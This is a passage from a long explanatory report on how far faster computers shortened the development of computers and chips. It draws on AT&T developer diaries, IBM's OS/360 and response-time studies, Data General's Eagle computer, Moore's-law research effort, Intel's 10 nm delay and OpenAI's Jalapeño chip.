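| The test laboratory | 2.7% |
| Documentation | 2.4% |
| Other software | 1.9% |
| Hardware | 1.0% |
| Other, including training, holidays and other assignments | 40.7% |

Waiting for the laboratory and for hardware took up 3.7% of the time, or about one month in 30. Waiting for reviews, experts and documents took 14.7%, or nearly four and a half months. Prompt answers from colleagues would have saved this engineer about four times as much time as unlimited equipment, provided the engineer had spent the saved time on the feature. However, this was only one person's project, and the researchers reconstructed it afterwards. The last category is also twice as large as all the others combined.

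Bradac and colleagues found that the engineer was blocked for about 70% of the time spent on requirements, when people agree what the feature should do, and for a similar share of the final testing. In one early period, reviews held up the work for four to seven consecutive days. During coding, the engineer was blocked only a third of the time. Most of the 13 diary-keepers happened to be in the coding phase, so their diaries probably miss the stages with the most waiting for other people.

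To check the diaries, a researcher watched seven developers, five from the diary group and two from outside it, for five full days each. The developers chose two of the days, and the other three were unannounced. On one of these days, a developer's diary had a single entry for design work from eight in the morning until six in the evening. The researcher's notes for that day have 13 entries, including lunch, a search for a paper and answers to colleagues' questions, and show only about five hours of design. Perry and colleagues consider the diaries accurate enough for blocks of several hours, but an entry marked "working" includes a good deal of other activity.

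Unplanned conversations and messages took up about 75 minutes a day. The developers dealt with a median of seven different people a day, not counting meetings. This number roughly doubled on days when they changed existing code, and reached 17 for a developer who had just started a change requested by a customer. Most of the extra contacts were requests for permission to change someone else's code. Calls to a help desk for passwords or to book time in the test laboratory, and questions about procedure, were slightly less common. As Perry and colleagues point out, the developers usually knew how to solve the technical problem but needed help to carry out the solution. A faster computer would not have helped them find the code's owner or get permission sooner.

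### Queues for the machine

Machines seriously limited at least the testing phase of OS/360. The programmers could write much of the system with the help of older computers, but they eventually had to test it on a System/360, which was still new. Brooks recommends giving half of a software schedule to testing and only a sixth to coding, and says that most projects he examined spent half their time on testing, whatever they had planned.

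IBM had estimated how many hours of machine time the project would need and had taken early machines from the factory. The machines sat idle for months, until all the teams began to debug their first components at once and all 16 were in constant use. The number of machines per programmer would not have revealed this problem, since it was more than enough at first and far too small later. The early machines were also unreliable and changed from day to day as engineers corrected their faults. A test could fail because of the hardware rather than a mistake in the program, and Brooks thought this uncertainty took away a programmer's incentive to look for the mistake.

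The managers first tried to keep the machines as busy as possible. A professional crew ran every test on whichever machine was free, and aimed to give each programmer four runs a day, about two and a half hours apart. After a few months of slow results and "mutual recriminations", the managers dropped this system and began to lend whole machines to teams. The 15 people writing the sorting program, for example, would have a machine to themselves for four to six hours, and no one else could use it even if it sat idle.

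The new arrangement may have left the machines slightly less busy, but according to Brooks productivity was "way up". Ten tests in one six-hour session were far more useful than ten tests three hours apart, because the programmers stayed concentrated and did not have to keep recalling what they had been doing. IBM had eased a real hardware shortage without adding a machine. The original rule had saved computer time, which was expensive and easy to measure, but wasted programmers' time.

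More computing could have achieved the same thing. With an interactive system, programmers type commands at a terminal and get answers at once. With a batch system, they hand in a job and collect the results later. Brooks had only one set of figures for large systems, again from Harr. Programmers produced 8,000 instructions per person-year on a program they wrote interactively, and between 2,100 and 4,000 on two comparable programs they wrote in batch. Brooks inferred that interactive work at least doubles productivity. The data cover only one interactive program and two batch programs of different sizes, so they can't support a precise figure.

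### Response times of less than a second

By the late 1970s interactive systems were common, and the delay that mattered had shrunk from hours to seconds. *The Economic Value of Rapid Response Time* (1982), by Doherty and Thadhani of IBM, presented evidence against designers' assumption that a pause of up to two seconds did no harm because users would spend it thinking about their next command.

Thadhani had counted the commands that programmers completed in an hour. They completed 180 when the computer took three seconds to respond and 371 when it took 0.3 seconds. At 180 an hour, each command takes 20 seconds and the computer accounts for only three of them, so Amdahl's law would predict about 208 commands an hour from a computer that responded ten times as fast. The rest of the gain came from the programmers, whose own time between commands fell from 17 seconds to 9.4.

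Doherty and Thadhani's explanation is that people keep a short sequence of actions in mind, and when a delay disrupts it, they have to work out again what they were going to do. Brooks had noticed the same effect in programmers who waited hours for a test. A record of working time can therefore seriously understate a hardware limit. Timing the work with a stopwatch would have attributed 15% of the time to the computer, but a faster computer saved more than half of it.

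The report later became known for a "Doherty threshold" of 400 milliseconds, below which computer use is supposed to become addictive. In *Doherty Threshold*, Rupert (2015) describes coming across the idea in a television drama. Thadhani's published figures can't be used to locate such a threshold, because they include no data between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds.

People who enter more commands on a fast computer are probably doing more work, rather than using more commands for the same task. At the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency, users entered about 90 commands in a session whether the computer was fast or slow. In 1979 a system there designed for 300 simultaneous users had almost 400, and the average response slowed to four seconds. The average session lengthened from 32 minutes to 48, which took up an extra 22,500 hours of users' time a month. Doherty and Thadhani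 report that the lost time was costing about $900,000 a month, 15 times the extra cost of the larger processor that the head of the computer centre wanted. Even if most of those hours were worth much less than their nominal price, the processor would clearly have cost less than the delays.

IBM also tested engineers who were designing computers. In an experiment at four laboratories, they laid out the wiring of a circuit card on a graphics terminal. As the response time fell from 0.6 seconds to 0.25, the time needed for the job fell from 82 minutes to 66 at one laboratory and from 36 to 23.5 at another. In this case, a faster computer helped engineers design the next one sooner, as the Extropians had supposed. But IBM had set up the task so that response time would be the main thing affecting it, and engineers ordinarily spend much of their week on other work.

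The most useful test covered a whole project at IBM's laboratory in Portsmouth, England. Managers gave one programming team faster connections to the computer, which cut the response time from 2.3 seconds to 0.84. They had estimated the project would need 30.8 months of programmers' time over 19 weeks. It took 18.7 months of programmers' time, 39% less, and finished four weeks early. The team produced 58% more per person than on a similar project six months before, and testers found fewer than half as many faults for a program of the same size. Doherty and Thadhani say the programmers explored a wider range of solutions than usual.

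This is good evidence that slow responses had been holding the team back, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The managers also gave each programmer their own terminal. They compared the team with an estimate and an earlier project, not with another team doing the same job, and people may work harder when they know their managers are testing something. IBM also sold the equipment that the report encouraged customers to buy. Judging by the figures, the team had only about five to seven people, so it would have had few of the problems that OS/360 had with a thousand people.

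### From working time to delivery dates

At Portsmouth the programmers' working time fell by 39%, but elapsed time fell by only 21%. In an organisation like AT&T's, the same saving in working time would have shortened delivery even less. If work on a feature took up 40% of the elapsed time, and better computers cut that work by 39% while everything else took as long as before, the feature would have been ready about 16% sooner. Halving the other 60%, spent waiting and on other things, would have made it ready 30% sooner.

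The second change would have had a drawback, however, because developers spent much of that time on useful work for other projects. A developer who refuses an urgent reassignment finishes one feature earlier but leaves a customer with a fault. Reassignment delayed the features, but it doesn't follow that AT&T as a whole would have developed its system faster without it. The diaries can't settle this because they tracked particular features, not what the firm gained from the other work.

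The diaries, like Brooks's list of small mishaps and Portman's list of lost time, record the immediate reason for each delay but not what would have prevented it. A programmer's log on OS/360 would have shown hours of waiting for a machine, but not that the rule for sharing the machines caused part of the delay.

IBM's two changes are better evidence about causes, although neither was a controlled experiment. In both cases, programmers became more productive when they could try something, see the result and try again before they lost their train of thought. IBM rescheduled time on its existing machines for OS/360, and installed faster lines and more terminals at Portsmouth.

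## Data General's Eagle computer and the contest for money and staff

The programmers at IBM and AT&T worked on products their companies had already decided to build. At Data General, a computer maker near Boston, groups of engineers sometimes had to compete for the right to build a new machine, which the company called "competition for resources". *Flying Upside Down* (Kidder, 1981) describes one of these groups from the inside. Kidder, a journalist, spent two years on the story, which also became the Pulitzer Prize-winning book *The Soul of a New Machine*.

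Data General sold minicomputers, much smaller and cheaper than mainframes. Its machines gave each item in memory a number 16 binary digits (bits) long, which allows about 65,000 different numbers, while 32 bits allow 4.3 billion. In 1977 a larger rival, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), introduced a 32-bit machine called the VAX, and customers were soon waiting a year for one. Falling memory prices had made such machines practical, as Clancy and Gruner explained in *FHP, SPRINT, VAX and Other Issues* (1977), an internal Data General memo. Hardware therefore affected when anyone could sell a 32-bit minicomputer, but it doesn't explain why Data General launched one between two and three years after DEC. Tom West, who led the group that Kidder followed, once took a VAX apart and found that many of its chips were familiar.

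### Fountainhead

Data General had started on a new design well before the VAX appeared. According to Data General's *The First 20 Years*, a company history, the engineer Ron Gruner first wanted to extend the Eclipse, the company's 16-bit computer. Earl Gilmore, the head of software, said that adapting the operating system would take 200 to 250 person-years, and this estimate ended the proposal. Gruner thought he had lost because Gilmore was better at company politics.

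In July 1975 six people, including Gruner, began the Fountainhead Project instead. They were told to build a great computer from scratch, without worrying about older machines. They could take the best engineers from other groups, which those left behind resented. Early in 1977 the company decided to move the project to North Carolina, where it hoped to attract talented staff. As many as half of the team refused to go, and the others lost six months setting up the new site and hiring. Managers also kept changing the project's aim. Bill Foster, who replaced Gilmore in 1976, wanted a machine that could compete with the VAX, and the team resisted. Foster's successor told them in 1979 to go back to the more ambitious design.

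Meanwhile, engineers at the headquarters in Westboro, Massachusetts, had proposed a simpler 32-bit machine called EGO. Clancy and Gruner, writing for Fountainhead, conceded that EGO was clean and carried little short-term risk, but opposed it because it had no advantage over the VAX and would duplicate their own work. They instead offered a quick version of Fountainhead called SPRINT. They calculated that in a market growing by 35% a year, a dollar of annual sales won now would become about $4.50 in five years, so delay would be expensive.

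Data General chose Fountainhead over EGO. The timeline in Clemson University's *Background Material on Data General MV/8000* shows that in September 1977 the Fountainhead team promised a machine within a year, and that it gave a demonstration in November 1981. If the company had approved EGO instead, and EGO had taken as long as its eventual replacement did, Data General would have had a 32-bit machine about seven months earlier than it did.

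### How West kept Eagle alive

The Eclipse Group, about thirty people under West, lost the contest. Carl Alsing, one of West's deputies, recalls in *Minicomputers*, an episode of the podcast Command Line Heroes, that the group took a 32-bit design to Edson de Castro, the company's president, who said a team in North Carolina was taking care of that. The group then offered an improved Eclipse with a mode bit, a switch that would make the machine behave like a slow 32-bit computer, but de Castro said he didn't want to see any design with a mode bit.

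West told managers that the next plan, called Eagle, was a fast Eclipse that would serve as "insurance" if something went wrong in North Carolina, but he told the engineers he wanted to recruit that it would beat the VAX. Alsing says that Carl Carman, the vice president of engineering, knew what the group was doing and paid for it without telling de Castro, but that salaries had to stay low. The group therefore hired about a dozen graduates straight from college, at around $20,000 a year. West also liked the idea that nobody would suspect beginners of building an important computer. In an article by Evan Ratliff quoted in *Son of the Souls of a New Machine* (2013), Alsing says that West expected his company to do the wrong thing, whereas most people expect theirs to do the right thing and are usually disappointed.

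All this took mostly West's time, not the engineers'. He believed that the group had to show constant progress, real or not, before other departments would help. He ordered circuit boards before the designs were finished and had the designers record some twenty hours of videotape about a computer that didn't work yet, so that he could publicise it within the company later. The engineers still had some paperwork. According to a student question in Clemson University's *The Soul of a New Machine*, Steve Wallach, Eagle's chief architect, got the software group to write a memo requesting an instruction that he himself wanted to add.

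### What the engineers were waiting for

De Castro's rule against a mode bit made the design harder. A mode bit lets a processor switch between two separate sets of instructions. Without one, the old Eclipse instructions had to keep working alongside the new 32-bit ones. Eagle had about 400 instructions in all, and the engineers had to write a small program, known as microcode, for each. Every step of the microcode set 75 electrical signals. More than twenty people were doing this in a hurry, and one person's work could easily contradict another's. The difficulty was technical, although by Alsing's account the rule came from the contest over who should build new machines. The rule also benefited customers, who could run their existing programs on Eagle unchanged.

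The design took about six months, and by January 1979 two partly assembled prototypes stood in a small borrowed laboratory. West had promised a working machine by April, a date he chose because nobody could prove it was impossible. Two shifts of engineers made quick progress at first, but the schedule began "slipping a week a week". Kidder thought the group had designed Eagle faster than was prudent. One of the more experienced newcomers complained that he could have solved the problems in his part properly if the managers had given him time. So some of the time saved on design was probably lost in debugging.

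Most of the debugging, however, was hard because Eagle contained thousands of chips and the engineers had to work out from the signals which part of the design was wrong. De Castro had once demanded to know why Gruner was taking so long over the first Eclipse, when de Castro and a colleague had built the company's original computer in two months. Gruner's private answer was that the Eclipse was vastly more complex, and Eagle was more complex than the Eclipse.

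The shortage of prototypes was a hardware limit. Engineers shared the two prototypes day and night, much as AI researchers now compete for their laboratories' chips. The programmers writing Eagle's operating system had to wait until October 1979, eighteen months into the project, for a prototype that ran at all. It crashed constantly, and they could use it for debugging only between four and five in the morning.

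The shortage of prototypes probably had as much to do with Eagle's low standing in the company as with the price of parts. West estimated that the essential hardware of a VAX cost $22,500 to manufacture, little more than a recruit's annual salary. A third Eagle prototype would have cost more because it was wired by hand, and someone would have had to copy every correction onto it.

The group partly got around the shortage with a simulator, a program that imitated Eagle's circuits so that engineers could test microcode without a prototype. Neal Firth, one of the recruits, remembers a run that had been going for ten or twelve hours when the letter E appeared on the console, followed by more letters, one at a time. The simulated machine was running its own diagnostic program and had begun to print the output. Firth estimates that the simulator was perhaps 100,000 times slower than the finished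 computer. At that speed, eleven hours of simulation cover 0.4 seconds of Eagle's running time, enough for nearly two million steps of microcode.

The simulator couldn't find a loose wire or a faulty chip, so the engineers still needed the prototypes to test the circuits. The simulator also made them depend on the speed of the computers they already had. A machine twice as fast would have printed the E in half the time. This dependence is a small, real example of the loop the Extropians argued about.

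Another hardware risk came from programmable array logic chips, or PALs, whose function an engineer sets by burning out tiny fuses. Correcting a circuit made of ordinary chips often means rewiring a board, but with PALs the engineers could sometimes burn a new chip instead. They cut one addition instruction from four cycles to three this way. PALs also let them fit all of Eagle's arithmetic on one board. But they now depended on a new component, and Clemson University lists difficulties with the supplier from the second half of 1979 into early 1980. It is hard to say how much these difficulties delayed the launch, because the group was still debugging the hardware and the software wasn't ready either.

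### The software and the launch

Bob Downs, who was in charge of the operating system, told managers that it would take nine person-years. He thought the true figure was three or four times higher but feared that they would reject it. He was counting on West's hardware being late enough for the programmers to finish, and it was. Work on the machine was approved on the basis of his estimate. Gilmore's estimate of at least 200 person-years had led to another machine being dropped. The estimates were for different machines, so they aren't directly comparable. But both men had a stake in the answer, and estimates made in such a contest are poor evidence of how much work a project needs.

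Once the company had committed to a launch date, Downs easily got more staff. His team grew towards 100 people, and each software group in the company lent someone to help convert the old 16-bit programs. Converting separate programs is easy to divide among many people, so adding so many of them late was less likely to cause the trouble that Brooks's law predicts.

Data General launched Eagle as the Eclipse MV/8000 in New York in April 1980, two years after the project began and a year later than West had promised. West had persuaded de Castro to let him announce it with only the old software, but the new operating system ran 128 terminals at the demonstration, though it was not yet reliable enough for ordinary commercial use. If the hardware had worked in April 1979, the company could have sold a machine that ran Eclipse programs, but customers would have had to wait for software that made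 full use of it. The company shelved Fountainhead, which never became a rival to Eagle.

### Whether a small team made the difference

Fountainhead, like Eagle, began as a small team with little interference, working in a suite of rented apartments. According to Data General's own history, the company had achieved all its earlier successes in this way. Foster blames Fountainhead's failure on the lack of any deadline or limit on cost, though he was also one of the managers who had tried to change its direction. Eagle had an easier task, since it built on the Eclipse and could use existing software, while Fountainhead had to start from nothing. With so many differences between the two projects, one can't conclude that Eagle succeeded because a small team escaped bureaucracy. Eagle also took more than thirty people, because the programmers who made the launch possible eventually outnumbered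 the hardware group.

Eagle is also famous because it worked. EGO came from the same building and had a similar aim, but the company cancelled it before anyone could find out whether it would succeed. Nobody learned whether Gruner's extended Eclipse or the group's two rejected proposals would have succeeded either. Early in 1979, West was afraid that his engineers might never get Eagle to work.

Eagle's engineers also worked long hours, often twelve a day, six days a week, without overtime pay. Thirty people working 72 hours a week put in as many hours as 54 people working 40, but the smaller team has only 435 pairs who might need to talk to each other, compared with 1,431 in the larger one. Long hours gave West more labour without more coordination, as long as tired engineers didn't make too many mistakes. Bielefeld University's *The Soul of a New Machine*, a review of the book, mentions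 an overworked engineer who quit while the others were struggling with faults lasting billionths of a second. Firth, however, says he did not feel exploited and still saw his wife and friends.

The group broke up soon afterwards. The company transferred West in November 1979, before the launch, and reorganised the group in the autumn of 1980. Many of its members had left by the following year, some of them burned out. A history of Eagle alone doesn't show how the break-up harmed later projects. The harm seems to have been limited, though, because Data General brought out a smaller version in 1981 and a more powerful one in 1983, and by late 1982 West was a vice president working on a portable computer.

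Much of what outsiders know about Eagle comes from West's side. Kidder's editor had been West's college roommate, and West agreed to the visits partly to raise the recruits' morale. According to the company's history, West and Carman wanted to keep Kidder away from business and management questions. In an online discussion posted by rbanffy (2025), one commenter doubts that anyone misled Kidder, because the book contains no major technical "howlers". But technical accuracy doesn't show that Kidder heard both sides of the argument about budgets.

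How much de Castro knew is particularly unclear. Alsing says the president learned what Eagle was only when the head of marketing asked for money to launch it. That is hard to reconcile with the company's history, which says de Castro had agreed beforehand to announce Eagle without new software. West had also presented the machine to the company's Product Board in June 1979. Kidder reports that West and some of his staff occasionally wondered whether de Castro had arranged everything, including their feeling that they were on their own. If so, Eagle was under the organisation's control all along, and de Castro had paid for a cheap second project in case the first one failed. The company's history concludes that its leaders were too slow to give Eagle enough resources. The programmers testing at four in the morning were short of a machine partly because the company had backed Fountainhead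 in 1977.

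## Designing and making faster microprocessors

Eagle's engineers could correct a mistake by rewiring a board or burning a new PAL. When the whole processor is on a single chip, engineers have to send the correction to a factory and wait months for new chips. Microprocessor designers also need computers more than Eagle's designers did, because nobody can place billions of transistors by hand. If faster computers speed up the development of their successors in any industry, they should do so in this one.

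### From specification to working chip

A chip project starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast and on how much power. Engineers then write the logic in something like a programming language, simulate it and correct the faults they find. Layout programs turn the logic into positions for transistors and wires, and check that every signal will arrive on time. The team then sends the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes masks, which work as stencils for light, and uses them to build the circuits layer by layer on a wafer. Engineers test the first chips, a stage called bring-up, and often order a revised version.

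| Stage | What faster computers shorten | What still takes calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Trial calculations of speed and power | Agreeing on what customers will want |
| Logic design | Little, until AI could write some of the logic | Engineers' thinking and reviews |
| Simulation and verification | Test runs | Finding out why a test failed |
| Layout | Placement, wiring and timing checks | Deciding what to give up when the design doesn't fit |
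| Fabrication | Almost nothing | Masks, hundreds of processing steps, packaging |
| Testing | Comparison with the simulated chip | Measurements on real chips, and a second trip through the factory after a serious fault |

Extra machines speed up verification a lot because a regression consists of many separate tests. A firm with twelve times as many computers can finish a twelve-hour regression in about an hour, so an engineer can try several changes in a day. Someone still has to trace the cause of each failure.

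Fabricating an advanced wafer usually takes about three months, and each layer has to be in place before the next can go on top. More equipment lets a factory make more wafers, but it doesn't shorten the processing steps. Some of the three months is spent queueing, so a factory can finish an urgent wafer sooner by moving it ahead of other customers' wafers. Computers save factory time mainly by catching faults in simulation, since fixing a fault in a finished chip can take another three months.

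Moore's law depends on better manufacturing as well as better chip designs. To fit more transistors into the same area, a manufacturer needs a new process, meaning the set of machines, materials and settings that produces smaller features. Engineers can simulate some of the physics, but they learn a great deal from trial wafers. If each trial takes three months, they can run many at once but can act on the results only about four times a year.

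### Eighteen times as much research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Hanson had asked for this kind of data on research effort in 1998.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2017 working paper, estimates the research effort behind faster chips from spending. It adds up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, and divides the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, so spending on laboratory equipment counts as researchers too. By this measure, effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year. Each unit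 of effort therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to that growth rate in 2014 as in 1971.

The size of the rise depends on which spending is counted. It falls to a factor of 8 if each firm's research is counted only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and grows to 26 with a broader definition. For Intel alone the factor is 347, but Intel was very young in 1971 and had only 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's growth. The blog Nintil counted the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the equipment makers, leaving out firms that only design chips. Their research effort rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, which matches the lowest industry-wide estimate but in less than half the time.

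Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a steady flow of them raises the transistor count by a steady percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, researchers had become about 64,000 times more productive by 2014. This is a fair criticism of Bloom and colleagues' title, and they had themselves suggested that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be more accurate. But the percentage is the right measure for the dispute about self-accelerating computers, because that dispute was about how long each doubling takes.

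Guzey and colleagues also show how the 18-fold increase could disappear. They start from the lower estimate of 8 and halve it, assuming that a growing share of semiconductor research went into things like solar cells and sensors. They then suppose that the average researcher became a quarter as productive because the most gifted people left for software, and that ageing, bureaucratic firms made research twice as hard. On these assumptions, the required effort fell by half. But all three adjustments are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the effort stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues replied by asking whether anybody really believed that as many researchers of equal quality were working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

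The adjustment for bureaucracy matters, even though its size is invented, because a rise in spending per doubling would look the same in these data whether the physics had become harder or the firms had become slower. Duplication can also raise spending per doubling. If two laboratories solve the same problem, the industry pays twice for one result, and this becomes more likely as the number of laboratories grows. Bloom and colleagues tested a version in which doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only about 68%. In that version, the effective increase in research is about ninefold, which is still large.

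These figures also weigh against one objection to recursive Moore's law, that harder problems would cancel out the gains from faster researchers. An 18-fold rise over 43 years, or about 21 doublings, means that each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the last, far below the 100% that would stop the acceleration. If the first doubling took two years and each one after that needed 14% more work than the last, Yudkowsky's series would end after 4.7 years instead of four. Even the extreme figure for Intel alone gives only 5.8 years. Waiting for trial wafers would have slowed the imaginary researchers much more than this rise in difficulty, but the calculation ignores the wait because it treats all research spending as thinking.

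The historical rate may not last either. Kressel reports in *The end of Moore's Law?* that industry sources expect the next doubling of transistor density to take ten years instead of two. Kressel adds that density alone is a poor measure of progress, since engineers also make computers faster by stacking circuits vertically and putting memory closer to the processor.

### A timetable for a whole industry

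A chipmaker cannot introduce a new manufacturing process alone. It needs lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns with light, as well as masks, light-sensitive chemicals, measuring instruments and design software that all work at the new feature size. These come from different companies, each of which has to start work years before the process is introduced. If one company finishes late, the others have to wait before anyone can use their products.

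The American industry dealt with this by agreeing on dates. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes how about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Irving, Texas, for three days in November 1992. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, chaired the workshop. Eleven working groups listed what the next five generations of chips would need up to 2007. They alternated between separate and joint sessions because some groups, such as lithography, could not settle their plans without others, such as those working on wiring and materials. They also divided up the cost of processing a wafer, with 35% for lithography and 5% for measurement. Semiconductor Digest describes the roadmap as a reference for chipmakers and for suppliers of equipment, materials and software.

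Almost 300 people attended the next workshop, in 1994. Many experts doubted that chips could go on becoming four times as complex every three years. But the participants couldn't agree on a slower rate, so the organisers kept the old one, Moore's law, as the plan for another 15 years.

Noam (2006), in *Moore's Law at risk from industry of delay*, calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy and compares it to "a giant bell tower" that synchronises the world's electronics firms. In Noam's account, a firm that falls behind adds engineers, money and partners, while a firm that gets too far ahead may find no buyers. Craig Barrett, a former head of Intel, says in *A Historical Perspective on Semiconductors and Moore's Law* (2009) that senior managers there felt the same pressure and were afraid of being in charge when the trend ended.

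One way to check whether these meetings set the pace is to compare the roadmap's dates for the start of production with Intel's actual dates, which come from AnandTech's *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*. Sizes are in nanometres (nm), or millionths of a millimetre, and the last roadmap date comes from the 1994 edition.

| Size in the roadmap (nm) | Expected start | Nearest Intel process (nm) | Actual start |
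|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2001 | 180 | 1999 |
| 120 | 2004 | 130 | 2001 |
| 100 | 2007 | 90 | 2003 |
| 70 | 2010 | 65 | 2005 |

The sizes are partly labels, so the match is rough. But Intel brought out a new process every two years when the early roadmaps had expected one every three, and by 2005 it was about five years ahead. The shared dates clearly didn't limit how fast Intel could move. Suppliers must have delivered their machines early too, and the industry wrote a new edition in 1997, so nobody had to keep to the old dates. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore and Intel promoted Moore's law and managed the roadmaps because Intel depended on other companies for materials and equipment. On this reading, the roadmap was more a way for the fastest firm to get its suppliers to keep up than a neutral timetable.

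An earlier plan suggests that money also limited the pace. In April 1991 nearly 100 specialists considered whether the United States could have a 120 nm process by 2000, about one generation ahead of forecasts. Spencer and Seidel recall that the industry generally thought this was possible but questioned whether it would be worth the cost. Intel began production at 130 nm in 2001, so the industry came close to the target anyway. The binding limit in 1991 was probably what firms expected to earn from going faster, rather than the machines or the ability to coordinate.

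Intel also had to coordinate its own factories. Barrett recalls that it had about six in the 1980s, each with its own equipment and recipes, and that moving a product from one to another was almost impossible. He proposed making all the factories identical, a policy called Copy Exactly, and told the 21 managers present that they couldn't outvote him. Intel could then move products easily between factories, so the policy relaxed an organisational limit without any advance in computing. Barrett doesn't say how much time this saved, and some engineers disliked losing the freedom to improve their own factory.

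Noam thought that companies would generally solve such problems, because competition forces them to speed up or fail. The dangerous delays, in Noam's view, were in government. Courts took years to settle disputes, rules for connecting rival telephone networks had taken more than a decade, and an American patent might soon take over five years. Noam's remedies included tripling the number of judges. Most of these examples concern the use of new technology rather than its development. Noam was also too optimistic about companies. The car maker that Loch and Terwiesch studied faced strong competition, yet its engineering changes still sat on desks for months.

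### Intel's late 10-nanometre process

Intel introduced a new manufacturing process every two years from 1999 until 2011. The 14 nm process then took three years, and the 10 nm process took five.

| When Intel gave the date | Date for 10 nm chips |
|---|---|
| Original plan | First shipments in the second half of 2016 |
| 2015 | Large volumes in the second half of 2017 |
| 2017 | First shipments in the second half of 2017, large volumes in the first half of 2018 |
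| 2018 | Small volumes already shipping, large volumes in 2019 |

In 2015 Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, blamed lithography for the delay to Intel's 10nm processors. He said that features kept getting harder to shrink and that the number of "multipattern steps" was increasing (eWeek, *Intel Confirms Delay in 10nm Processors to 2017*). He added that the industry had never gone so long without a new generation of lithography (DV Hardware, *Intel admits 10nm is delayed, confirms 14nm Kaby Lake*).

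The light in the existing machines had too long a wavelength to print such fine lines in one pass, so Intel printed a single layer in several passes, each producing part of the pattern. Every pass takes time, has to line up with the others, and may ruin the chip. Suppose a chip has 20 critical layers and each pass spoils one chip in 200. Then 90% of the chips survive with one pass per layer, but only 67% survive with four. SlashGear's *Intel 10nm Roadblock Delays Cannon Lake Again* reports that Intel had trouble reaching a high enough yield (the share of chips that work) to sell the chips commercially.

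On this evidence, Intel was held back by a lack of hardware, in this case printing machines rather than computers. Machines using extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength, could print such lines in fewer passes, but they weren't ready for mass production. Intel could do little to speed this up because, as Kressel notes, the Dutch company ASML has a near monopoly on advanced lithography.

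But TSMC had the same machines, and in 2018 it began mass production of a process with a similar density, which it called 7 nm, without using extreme ultraviolet light. The lack of new machines made the step difficult, but it can't explain why Intel was later than TSMC. The cause must be what Intel tried to do with the machines, or how well it did it. Lack of money probably wasn't the reason. Nintil calculates that Intel's annual research spending grew 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015 and was by far the largest in the industry. Nintil wonders if some companies got worse at finding ideas.

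That suggests management was at fault but doesn't show what the managers did wrong. The best direct evidence is the series of missed dates. Fox Business' *Intel Corp. Delays Its 10-Nanometer Cannon Lake Chip* reports that in 2015 Krzanich promised "millions of units" for the second half of 2017 while belittling rival manufacturers. Either the engineers didn't know how far they were from a working process, or their doubts didn't reach the people who set the dates. An optimistic date can stop a company from preparing an alternative while everyone believes the main plan is only a few months from success, although it can't by itself make a yield worse.

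Intel needed an alternative because it designed each processor for a particular manufacturing process. Each year it had alternated between moving an existing design to smaller transistors and introducing a new design. When the 10 nm process was delayed, the designs that depended on it were delayed too. AnandTech's comparison of Intel's old and new plans shows Cannonlake, the first 10 nm processor, moving from 2016 to 2017, and the new design after it moving from 2017 to 2018. Intel filled the gap with Kaby Lake, an extra 14 nm processor. Giving the designers faster computers would not have changed those dates, because the delay was in manufacturing. A design that could be made on either process would have helped, but Intel would have had to choose that approach years earlier.

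AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, avoided this problem by having TSMC make its chips. Nintil cites a test of processor speed in which AMD's chips became about six times faster between 2016 and 2020, while Intel's became 1.5 times faster. The comparison exaggerates AMD's success because AMD started far behind. AMD's research budget also excludes what TSMC spent on the manufacturing process.

### What AI has changed in chip design

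In June 2026 OpenAI announced its first chip, Jalapeño, which runs finished AI models rather than training new ones. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design with help from the chip company Broadcom. According to OpenAI (2026), the companies went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, possibly the fastest development of any advanced chip of this kind, and OpenAI's own models sped up parts of the work. An advanced chip usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*.

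In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's laboratory at its invitation, date the start of design work to the middle of 2024 and count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025. This figure and the nine-month figure can both be right if OpenAI spent the first seven months hiring people and deciding what to build. Those months are also part of development, and including them brings Jalapeño much closer to the usual range. OpenAI's announcement also describes the nine months in one place as "from design to production", although tape-out comes well before production.

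| Stage of the Jalapeño project | Date |
|---|---|
| First hiring and early design | Middle of 2024 |
| Start of OpenAI's nine months | About February 2025 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 |
| First chips in the laboratory | About May 2026 |
| First published measurements | August 2026 |
| First use in data centres, as planned | End of 2026 |
| Large-scale production, as planned | During 2027, mostly late in the year |

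The dates for the start of the nine months and for the first chips are calculated from durations given by OpenAI and by Shan and colleagues. They imply that about six months passed between tape-out and bring-up, while factories made and packaged the chips. AI did not obviously shorten this period. A revised chip, which should do about 25% more work for the same power, was in the factory in August 2026 and had to go through the same steps.

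Suppose the nine months of design would otherwise have taken 18 to 24, and everything else had stayed the same. The whole project, from the first hiring to large-scale production at the end of 2027, would have lasted 51 to 57 months instead of about 42. Cutting the design time by half or more would therefore have shortened the project by 18% to 26%, which is another example of Amdahl's law. This estimate is generous because it attributes the entire saving to AI.

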